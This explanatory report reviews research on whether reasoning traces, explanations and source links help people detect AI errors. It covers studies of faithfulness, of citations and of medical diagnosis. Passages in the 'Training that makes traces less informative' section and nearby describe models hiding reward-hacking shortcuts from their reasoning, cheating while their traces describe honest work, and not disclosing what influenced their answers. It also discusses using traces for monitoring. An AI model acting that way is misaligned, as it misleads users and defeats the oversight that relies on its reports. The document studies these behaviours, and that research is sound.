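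One model's trace included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." This is a terrible reason, but seeing it is more useful to a user than seeing a sensible argument for the same answer, because the user then knows to discard the answer.

### Changing the trace itself

Another way to test faithfulness is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after a key step is corrupted, it probably wasn't relying on that step. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, cut Claude models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it. They found that the reasoning influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

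A trace can also determine a model's answer without the model reporting this afterwards. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' traces. This reliably changed the answers, but most of the models rarely disclosed the insertions' influence. One large Qwen model disclosed plausible insertions about 71% of the time and extreme ones only 17.9% of the time. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, its explanation may therefore differ from its trace.

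*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes a definition that doesn't depend on a planted hint. It sets three requirements for a trace *C* that comes between a prompt *P* and an answer *A*:

- Sufficiency: the trace contains the information needed to arrive at the answer.
- Completeness: for someone who has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing to their ability to predict the answer. In the notation of information theory, *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to 0.
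- Necessity: the model actually uses the trace, so changing the trace can change the answer.

The laptop trace is incomplete because someone who had read all of it could still predict the recommendation better if they also knew which laptop the user liked. A trace can meet one requirement and fail another, for example by containing a full solution that the model never used.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

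Even when a trace influences the answer, readers may misjudge how. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) examined traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple school maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one.

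Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a marked sentence in a reasoning trace and had to pick which one of four earlier sentences had changed it when deleted. They also saw what the model had written after that earlier sentence was deleted. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Participants did no better if they took longer, had a scientific background or used AI often. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

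One of the questions may help explain the low scores. The problem was about a runner who does 60-metre sprints, and the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option was an earlier sentence that gave the same distance, but the model could still get the distance from the problem without it. The correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When this filler was removed, the model wrote a different sentence next.

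Someone who chose the sentence about the distance had understood the arithmetic. The experiment is good evidence that people can't work out how a model uses its text by reading it. It is much weaker evidence that they can't follow the argument or find a mistake in it, because Levy and colleagues did not test that.

People may not notice unfaithful explanations either. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which users who saw an unfaithful explanation on its own rated the response just as trustworthy as one with a genuine explanation.

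### What summaries leave out

Faithfulness tests on traces are weak evidence about products that show only a summary, because a summary can leave out a hint that the trace mentions. Google moved Gemini from raw traces to summaries in 2025, as VentureBeat reported in *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. If traces mention a hint in 75% of the cases where it changed the answer, and summaries keep half of those mentions, users will see it in 37.5% of cases.

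That calculation is hypothetical, but Young measured a similar drop from traces to final answers. A word search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers written for the user. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A chatbot's reply can therefore leave out an influence that its trace mentions, even when the reply includes an explanation.

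The summary of a model's reasoning is sometimes empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a test of an OpenAI model on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model averaged 1,700 to 3,500 tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning per case. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt.

### Training that makes traces less informative

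Developers might hope to make a model behave better by penalising bad reasons in its trace. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

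Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model did not take fewer of them, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

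In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. The run with the drop was small and not part of any production model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

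A model's visible reasoning can also be misleading when training doesn't penalize bad reasons. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs with a common setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The model learned to cheat on its tasks while its visible reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them.

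### Checking an answer and checking a motive

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the user wants from the trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithful traces, which show the reasoning that produced the answer, from valid ones, whose reasoning is sound. A valid trace is enough for someone who only wants to check the answer. In the maze experiments, for example, the drawn routes were enough for this.

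By checking the steps, readers can even detect the effect of a hint that the trace never mentions. In Young's experiment, the hinted options were wrong, so any trace that argued for one had to contain a false premise or a bad inference, which a reader with enough knowledge and patience could find.

This doesn't work for finding out whether the model used a forbidden or biased reason. Suppose an AI advises against interviewing a job applicant, and its trace cites two years of experience where the advert asked for three. A recruiter can confirm both numbers. But if the AI recommended other applicants with two years' experience, the real reason may have been the applicant's age, even though every step in the trace is true. A better check is to submit the same application with a different age and see whether the advice changes. This is a form of the hint test, and it works even if the user never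 sees a trace.

The distinction also matters for legal duties to explain automated decisions. In the Austrian phone contract case, a valid argument against the customer's creditworthiness would not satisfy the duty if the automated assessment had been based on something else.

### Evidence or thought?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that people should stop reading traces as thought. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, they accept that traces often look like tidy human scratch work, but say this reveals little about whether models use them the way people use scratch work. Kambhampati told VentureBeat that DeepSeek-R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. Palod and colleagues, including Kambhampati, cite experiments in which models gave correct answers after traces that meant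 nothing to a reader.

Others argue that a trace can help a monitor detect bad behaviour even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal computation, a view Young attributes to Baker and colleagues. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, supports this view. In its tests, leading models had little ability to control what their traces contained, which makes it harder for them to hide a bad reason. But this may not hold for every model, since Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control.

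These views are easier to reconcile when a trace mentions a bad reason than when it doesn't. A mention is grounds for suspicion, even if the trace is a poor record of everything else. The absence of a mention is more reassuring when the faithfulness rate is higher. Suppose a forbidden cue decides 20 answers in 100, and traces never mention it for the other 80. If the faithfulness rate is 75%, traces mention the cue for 15 of the 20 answers it decided. That leaves 85 traces that don't mention it, and the cue decided five of those answers, or about 6%. If the rate is 25%, the cue decided 15 of the 95 answers whose traces don't mention it, or about 16%, which is only slightly below the original risk of 20%.

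## Do source citations make people check?

Users who open source links can check an answer without relying on the model's own account of its reasoning. Users who don't open them may still trust the answer more just because the links are there.

### Links and explanations compared

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In the first round, ChatGPT's first reply was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. Over the whole study, people reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. One question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had first accepted its answer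 learned this from a source. But in four other cases, people checked sources and still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw replies from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

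| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes spent, right answer | Minutes spent, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The increase for right answers was not statistically significant on its own, but the links' effects on right and wrong answers differed significantly (*p* = 0.002). That difference is the better evidence that links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

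Even with links, people were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Links raised *d′* from about −0.33, which is worse than guessing, to 0.15, which is slightly better. With bare answers, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

Chatbots often show an explanation and links together. In this experiment, people who saw both accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw neither. Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points when there was no explanation and by six when there was one. This could suggest that explanations weaken the benefit of links, but the interaction was not significant for reliance or accuracy. It was significant for what people reported about the answers. For example, when Theta was right, people rated its justification 2.58 out of 7 for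 an answer alone, 4.45 with links, 5.52 with an explanation and 5.99 with both, so each addition raised the rating less when the other was already there.

Links alone were best for catching errors, but an explanation alone would lead to more correct decisions if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would decide correctly in 69% of cases with links alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both.

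Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at just under half. People accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and still accepted 69.7% of those with contradictory ones (*p* = 0.002), even though the contradiction was on the screen. The contradictions arose naturally in three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

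### What happened when people clicked

Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that included links. Most people (189 of 308) never opened one, while 45 opened at least one every time. Participants clicked a little less often when there was also an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086).

| Links | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
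|---|---|---|
| None shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Shown but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a link tended to make better decisions and spent about one extra minute per question. But they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Some may have read a page that didn't settle the question, and others may have skimmed the page for anything that agreed with Theta.

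People who had links but didn't open them accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who had no links, which doesn't fit the idea that ignored links create false trust. This comparison is weak because people chose whether to click, and those who didn't may have differed in how much they knew or how carefully they read.

The links did make people more confident. When Theta was wrong, people's confidence in their final answer averaged 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no links. But missing links didn't help people spot errors in this experiment, because answers with and without links were wrong equally often.

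The extra time people spend for each additional error they catch depends on how often the AI is wrong. If ten answers in 100 were wrong and people behaved as they did here, they would spend about 22 more minutes in total and catch one more error when links were added to bare answers. They would also accept five or six more right answers.

### Random links

Kim and colleagues used good links, so their experiment can't show how bad ones affect people. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested links that were unrelated to the answer. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Each reply came with no citations, one citation or five. Some people got citations from a web search on the reply, and others got citations chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

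Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, trust was 0.39 points higher with relevant citations than with none, and 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the increase they report is only about 0.13 points, which by a rough calculation is indistinguishable from zero. They also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them, so the results are less certain than they look.

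The researchers also recorded whether people checked a citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 replies with citations, or 9.8%. They gave lower trust ratings to the replies they checked. When they checked random citations, they rated the replies at 7.55, no higher than replies without citations. They may have noticed that the address was irrelevant, or checked because they already doubted the reply. Seeing a random citation did not lower people's trust in later replies.

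This experiment measured trust, not whether people accepted wrong answers, so it can't show that citations cause over-reliance. Participants also asked their own questions, and many may have already known the answers.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides stronger evidence that links and citations increase trust in AI search even when they are incorrect or invented. It reports a preregistered experiment on a sample representative of the US population. People who trusted AI search more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who checked citations trusted less. People may click because they doubt the answer, or because they believe it and want to read more.

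*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) argues that doctors may rely on the presence of a source instead of scrutinizing the advice. But its experiment had no group without citations, so it can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the advice.

### Clicks in everyday use

People open links much less often outside experiments. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to be tracked. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to these pages and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked a search result on 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages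 without one.

The 1% figure is probably slightly low, because the researchers collected at most three links per summary and Google often lists more behind a button. It also doesn't show how often people should have clicked. Someone who looks up the boiling point of ethanol to settle a quiz question has little reason to read a source.

Searches that produce summaries also tend to be longer than other searches and are more often phrased as questions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the same data and found that the drop in clicks on ordinary results remained after they adjusted for these differences. A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which followed 1,000 users for two weeks according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), gives better evidence that summaries cause the drop. Xu, Iqbal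 and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, report that the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and did not make users more satisfied. So a summary with links can lead people to look at fewer sources than they would without it.

Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't necessarily make them open links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate, without mentioning the references. Students clicked references most often in ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%, and hovered over them at about 22%. They were highly satisfied with most of the chatbots, including some with poor references. With 12 students, these rates are a rough guide.

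Surveys give a higher figure, but they rely on what people say they do. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 9% of respondents across 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often click through to the original source, which is roughly four in ten of the users. Chatbot users who clicked through were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they did so to verify the news or learn about its source. People who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news, so they may check more than most.

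### Do the links support the claims?

Checking a link only helps if the page bears on the claim. According to Kim and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that early AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and made statements that their sources didn't support. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated AI assistants' answers about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%.

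Xu and colleagues carried out a much larger audit of Google's AI summaries in March and April 2026. They ran 55,393 trending searches, collected 7,583 summaries and used a language model to split them into separate claims. The model then compared each claim with the text of the pages the summary cited. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of its verdicts in a test sample of 100.

The cited pages supported 89.0% of the 98,020 claims. They didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. In one contradiction, a summary said the crewed Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

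Here 11% of claims failed, but a summary contained about 13 claims on average, so only 41.9% of summaries had support for every claim. The journalists' 45% is also a share of whole answers, so it shouldn't be compared with the 11%.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The researchers did not read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed between the search and the check. But the audit counted a claim as supported if *any* of the summary's sources supported it, so a user who opens only the link beside a sentence could find no support there even though another source confirms it.

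The audit found that the quality of a summary's sources was largely unrelated to how accurately the summary reported them, so a citation to a well-known website is weak evidence that the summary reports it correctly. Even when the cited page supports a claim, the page itself may be wrong.

Some AI answers give users no sources to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's summaries for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 cited none. Summaries were less likely to cite sources for longer, more complex and riskier questions, so users more often had nothing to check when a mistake could do more harm.

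### Checking one citation out of ten

AI answers often have about ten citations, more than most people will open. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, found median citation counts between 10 and 12 for English-language answers from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's summaries.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with its own citation, and each claim has an independent 11% chance of lacking support. The chance that all ten have support is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%. The table shows what a user gains by checking claims at random.

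| Citations checked | Chance of finding an unsupported claim | Chance that the whole answer has support, if every check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31% |
| 1 | 11% | 35% |
| 3 | 30% | 44% |
| 5 | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 69% | 100% |

One successful check therefore provides very little evidence that the other nine claims are correct. A user who opens one link, finds that it supports the claim and then accepts the whole answer has barely reduced their risk of missing an error.

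If real errors were independent, though, only about 22% of the summaries in Xu and colleagues' audit would have had support for every claim, but 42% did. Unsupported claims must therefore be concentrated in certain answers, which makes a failed check more informative. Suppose half of all answers contain only supported claims, while each claim in the other half has a 22% chance of lacking support. The overall rate is still 11%. A successful check raises the chance that the whole answer has support from 54% to 61%. A failed check means the answer is from the half with unsupported claims, so the risk for each of the nine remaining claims doubles from 11% to 22%.

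Users can gain much more by checking the claim where a mistake would do the most harm. Someone asking about taking a prescription medicine abroad might get ten claims about packing, paperwork and whether the country allows the drug. If only a mistake about whether the drug is allowed could get them arrested, opening the link for that claim deals with most of the danger, provided the page is reliable and up to date.

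People open links too rarely to catch many errors. A hundred such answers would contain about 110 unsupported claims. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened at least one link in 26% of answers. If users opened one random link that often, they would check about three of those 110 claims. At Pew's rate of 1%, they would check about one of the roughly 1,000 unsupported claims in 900 answers.

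Asking another AI to check the citations may not solve the problem. In *GhostCite* (2026), researchers gave 13 language models 100 bibliographic references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. The models could search online but were right only 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing. The best one scored 56%, mainly by rejecting nearly everything, including all 50 invalid references and 88% of the valid ones. Judging whether a page supports a claim is a different task, and Xu and colleagues' model did it well when given the text of the pages.

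Showing users the relevant passage can help them check an AI answer faster. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging AI answers about a document: the full document, passages that a search tool retrieved from it, and a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged about as well as people with the full document, and faster. The explanations also made people faster, but led them to rely on the AI too much and made them less accurate.

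## Do experts catch more errors with explanations than laypeople do?

People who know a subject can more easily check an explanation about it. Suppose an AI says that a car's battery is dead because the headlights are dim. A mechanic knows that a failing alternator also dims the headlights and can test for it, while many drivers would take the dim lights as proof. Most experiments so far used online workers, students or other people without special training, so explanations might work better for professionals than they did for those participants. Researchers have looked for this difference mainly in medicine.

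### Laypeople judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments on skin disease. (A different Xu's team audited Google's summaries.) In the first, 623 people with no medical background learned the usual warning signs of melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), such as asymmetry and irregular borders. Each person then judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from an AI that was right about ten of them and wrong about two.

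The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays. All four showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. One showed nothing else, and each of the others added a heat map of the image areas that most influenced the prediction, three similar images, or a written explanation.

The similar images all had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, so unlike the examples in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, they could not show that the AI had failed on similar cases. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that had no part in the diagnosis. The researchers gave it the image and the AI's prediction, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which they say may have made the text sound confident.

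Some participants judged each image alone before they saw the AI's output. The table shows how their accuracy then changed, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

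There were only two possible answers, so anyone who misjudged the same image as the AI gave the same wrong answer. People who saw written explanations therefore became 21.1 points more likely to share the AI's mistakes, compared with 14.6 points for people who saw only the prediction. In every row, the loss is between 1.5 and 1.7 times the gain. The displays seem to differ mainly in how strongly they moved people towards the AI's answer.

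The evidence for this difference is modest. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations brought an extra gain when the AI was right (*p* = 0.18) and an extra loss when it was wrong (*p* = 0.11), but neither effect was statistically significant on its own. The two were significant only when taken together (*p* = 0.03), and the difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

Because the AI was usually right, people with written explanations still had the largest overall gain in accuracy. Compared with the AI's prediction alone, explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. At those rates, adding explanations would lower overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

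Across all four displays, the AI's help raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points, so people raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people improved more with written explanations than with equally poor heat maps or similar images. They benefited because the AI was right, but the result suggests that they couldn't tell a weak written explanation from a good one. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and its explanation said "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Someone who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign would find this convincing. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between how confident people were and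 whether they were right.

### Physicians naming skin diseases

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience had a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases, including Lyme disease and eczema, and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. The table shows how many percentage points each display added to these figures.

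| Display | First diagnosis right | Any of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. That is true for the first diagnosis, but they did better with heat maps when all three diagnoses are counted. Clinicians scored 8.1 points lower with the written explanation than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher). These results give no sign that explanations improve physicians' accuracy, though they don't show that explanations harm it.

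Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about two percentage points with any display, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's mistakes. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the physicians were right in only one case in nine to begin with, so their accuracy could not drop much. If a patient has Lyme disease and a physician switches from eczema to the AI's diagnosis of psoriasis, the physician has adopted the AI's mistake, but their accuracy stays the same. The laypeople started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

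The physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about four-fifths of cases, but even with its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only about a third. Many physicians seem to have added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first, since one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60% of cases. Someone who mostly sticks to their own answer will avoid many of the AI's mistakes without being good at recognising them.

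One result does favour written explanations for physicians. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). This could be useful if physicians refer patients to a specialist when they feel unsure.

### Medical students on the same task

The two experiments differed in their tasks, images and AI models as well as their participants, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted a participant as "deferential" if the participant gave right answers only where the AI was right.

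After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less. These differences are the study's best evidence that expertise protects people from the AI's mistakes.

The measure has a flaw, however, because it counts people as deferential even if they ignored the AI and made mistakes of their own. A physician with an 11.5% chance of naming a disease correctly has about a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing it in both of two cases. Some of the difference between students and physicians may therefore reflect their ability to recognise the diseases rather than their deference to the AI. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential laypeople were less accurate before they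 saw the AI's advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). Less skilled people are more likely to miss the relevant images with or without an AI.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia DBMI), an article from the lead author's department, reports that *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a new title. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) gives the same main accuracy figures as the earlier preprint and adds that the physicians' better result with the prediction alone was not significant.

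The preprint's figures only partly support Columbia DBMI's statement that resistance to bad advice "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". People with 10 to 20 years' experience were clearly less often deferential than those with one to three years. But the differences from that same group were small and not statistically significant for people with five to ten years' experience and for those with more than 20.

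### Who answers first

The researchers also varied the order of the human and AI judgments in both experiments. Some participants answered before they saw the AI's output and could then change their answer. Others saw the AI's output with the image, answered, and then reconsidered once the output had disappeared.

People who saw the AI first gave more accurate first answers, as one would expect when the AI is better than its users. By the second answer, those who had answered first had seen the same information, and the advantage was gone. Compared with those who saw the AI first, laypeople who answered first ended up 0.5 points more accurate, and physicians who answered first ended up 2.0 points less accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant.

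Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, because more people were deferential when the AI's came first. Among laypeople, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant for any display. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19.0 points before adjustment for other differences and 12.1 points after (95% interval −4.4 to 28.6).

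Columbia DBMI describes the physicians who saw the AI's advice first as "noticeably more likely" to defer to it, but the data are compatible with both a large effect and none. The order still matters for interpreting the rest of the study, because the physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice comes from those who answered before seeing the AI's advice. That finding may not apply to physicians whose software shows a diagnosis as soon as the image opens.

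### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Explanations fared much better in an experiment with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two scans, taken from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses without a list of options.

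One group worked without AI, and the other three saw one of these outputs from GPT-4:

- a standard output, which gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a short reason for each
- a step-by-step explanation, which gave one diagnosis and went through the findings behind it

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output (0.3 to 14.2), and this comparison better measures what the steps added. Radiologists who saw the standard output or the ranked list were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

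Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. Where a cell has two figures, one is for cases with a correct explanation and the other for cases with an incorrect one. The figures for the ranked list refer to its first diagnosis.

| Output | Model's diagnosis right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
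|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 81.2% and 90.1% | 25.0% and 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 75.0% and 87.7% | 63.3% and 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 90.8% and 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less often with the steps than with the ranked list, but about as often as with the standard output.

The advantage of the steps over the standard output seems to come from the cases where the model was right. The percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists followed 340 of 368 right diagnoses with the steps and 320 of 360 with the standard output. These were 73.9% and 66.7% of all answers in each group, a gap of 7.2 points, which is the same as the gap in overall accuracy. About 4.4 points came from the model giving more right diagnoses when asked for steps, and the other 2.8 from radiologists accepting a larger share of the right diagnoses.

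Outside those cases, the two groups gave about the same number of right answers per 100 cases. The group with steps had slightly fewer wrong diagnoses to correct, so it may have corrected a slightly larger share. But the model was wrong in only four cases with the steps and five with the standard output, and these were not all the same cases, so one unusually misleading scan could change the result.

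Asking the model for steps changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, so the researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the steps still did better than the standard output (*p* = 0.016). When they looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the steps, though they note that this analysis excludes cases where the AI's help made a larger difference. Why the steps work matters to an organisation that is counting on them to expose the model's errors, but it might not matter to one that only wants more accurate diagnoses.

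The ranked list did badly even though doctors often work with such lists. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities. They also suggest that the list lacked explicit reasoning, but it gave a short reason for each diagnosis. The cases the model got wrong in this format may simply have been harder for people too.

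GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. Like the physicians in the skin experiment, the radiologists would have scored higher by accepting everything the AI suggested.

The steps helped general radiologists about as much as subspecialists, and people with more than 12 years in radiology about as much as those with less. This is weak evidence about expertise, because everyone in the experiment was a specialist and the subgroups were small.

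### Doctors reading outside their specialty

Many doctors use AI for tasks they have learned but do not specialise in. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 with only the AI's finding, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. A model trained on real radiology reports generated the written explanations.

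When the AI was wrong, the participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Written explanations therefore misled people with medical training too. Averaged over all the X-rays, however, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI's finding was wrong but the written explanation was mostly correct, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. For example, an explanation might correctly describe a hazy patch at the base of one lung as a possible sign of pneumonia, when the real cause is a partly collapsed lung. A doctor who checks the X-ray will find the patch, and may accept the diagnosis because the description was accurate.

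The combination of heat map and text worked best when right findings came with mostly correct explanations and wrong findings came with poor ones. In those cases, people were 6.3 points more accurate with both than with neither. When the explanations didn't match the advice in quality, they tended to do harm. Doctors can't know in advance which kind of case they have, so the benefit depends on how often the AI's wrong answers come with visibly poor explanations.

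On average, participants nevertheless liked the model with written explanations best. They thought the one with heat maps was 17% less accurate, although both were equally accurate. They spent 36.0 seconds on each X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. In a clinic that reads 200 X-rays, text explanations would add about 23 minutes of work a day.

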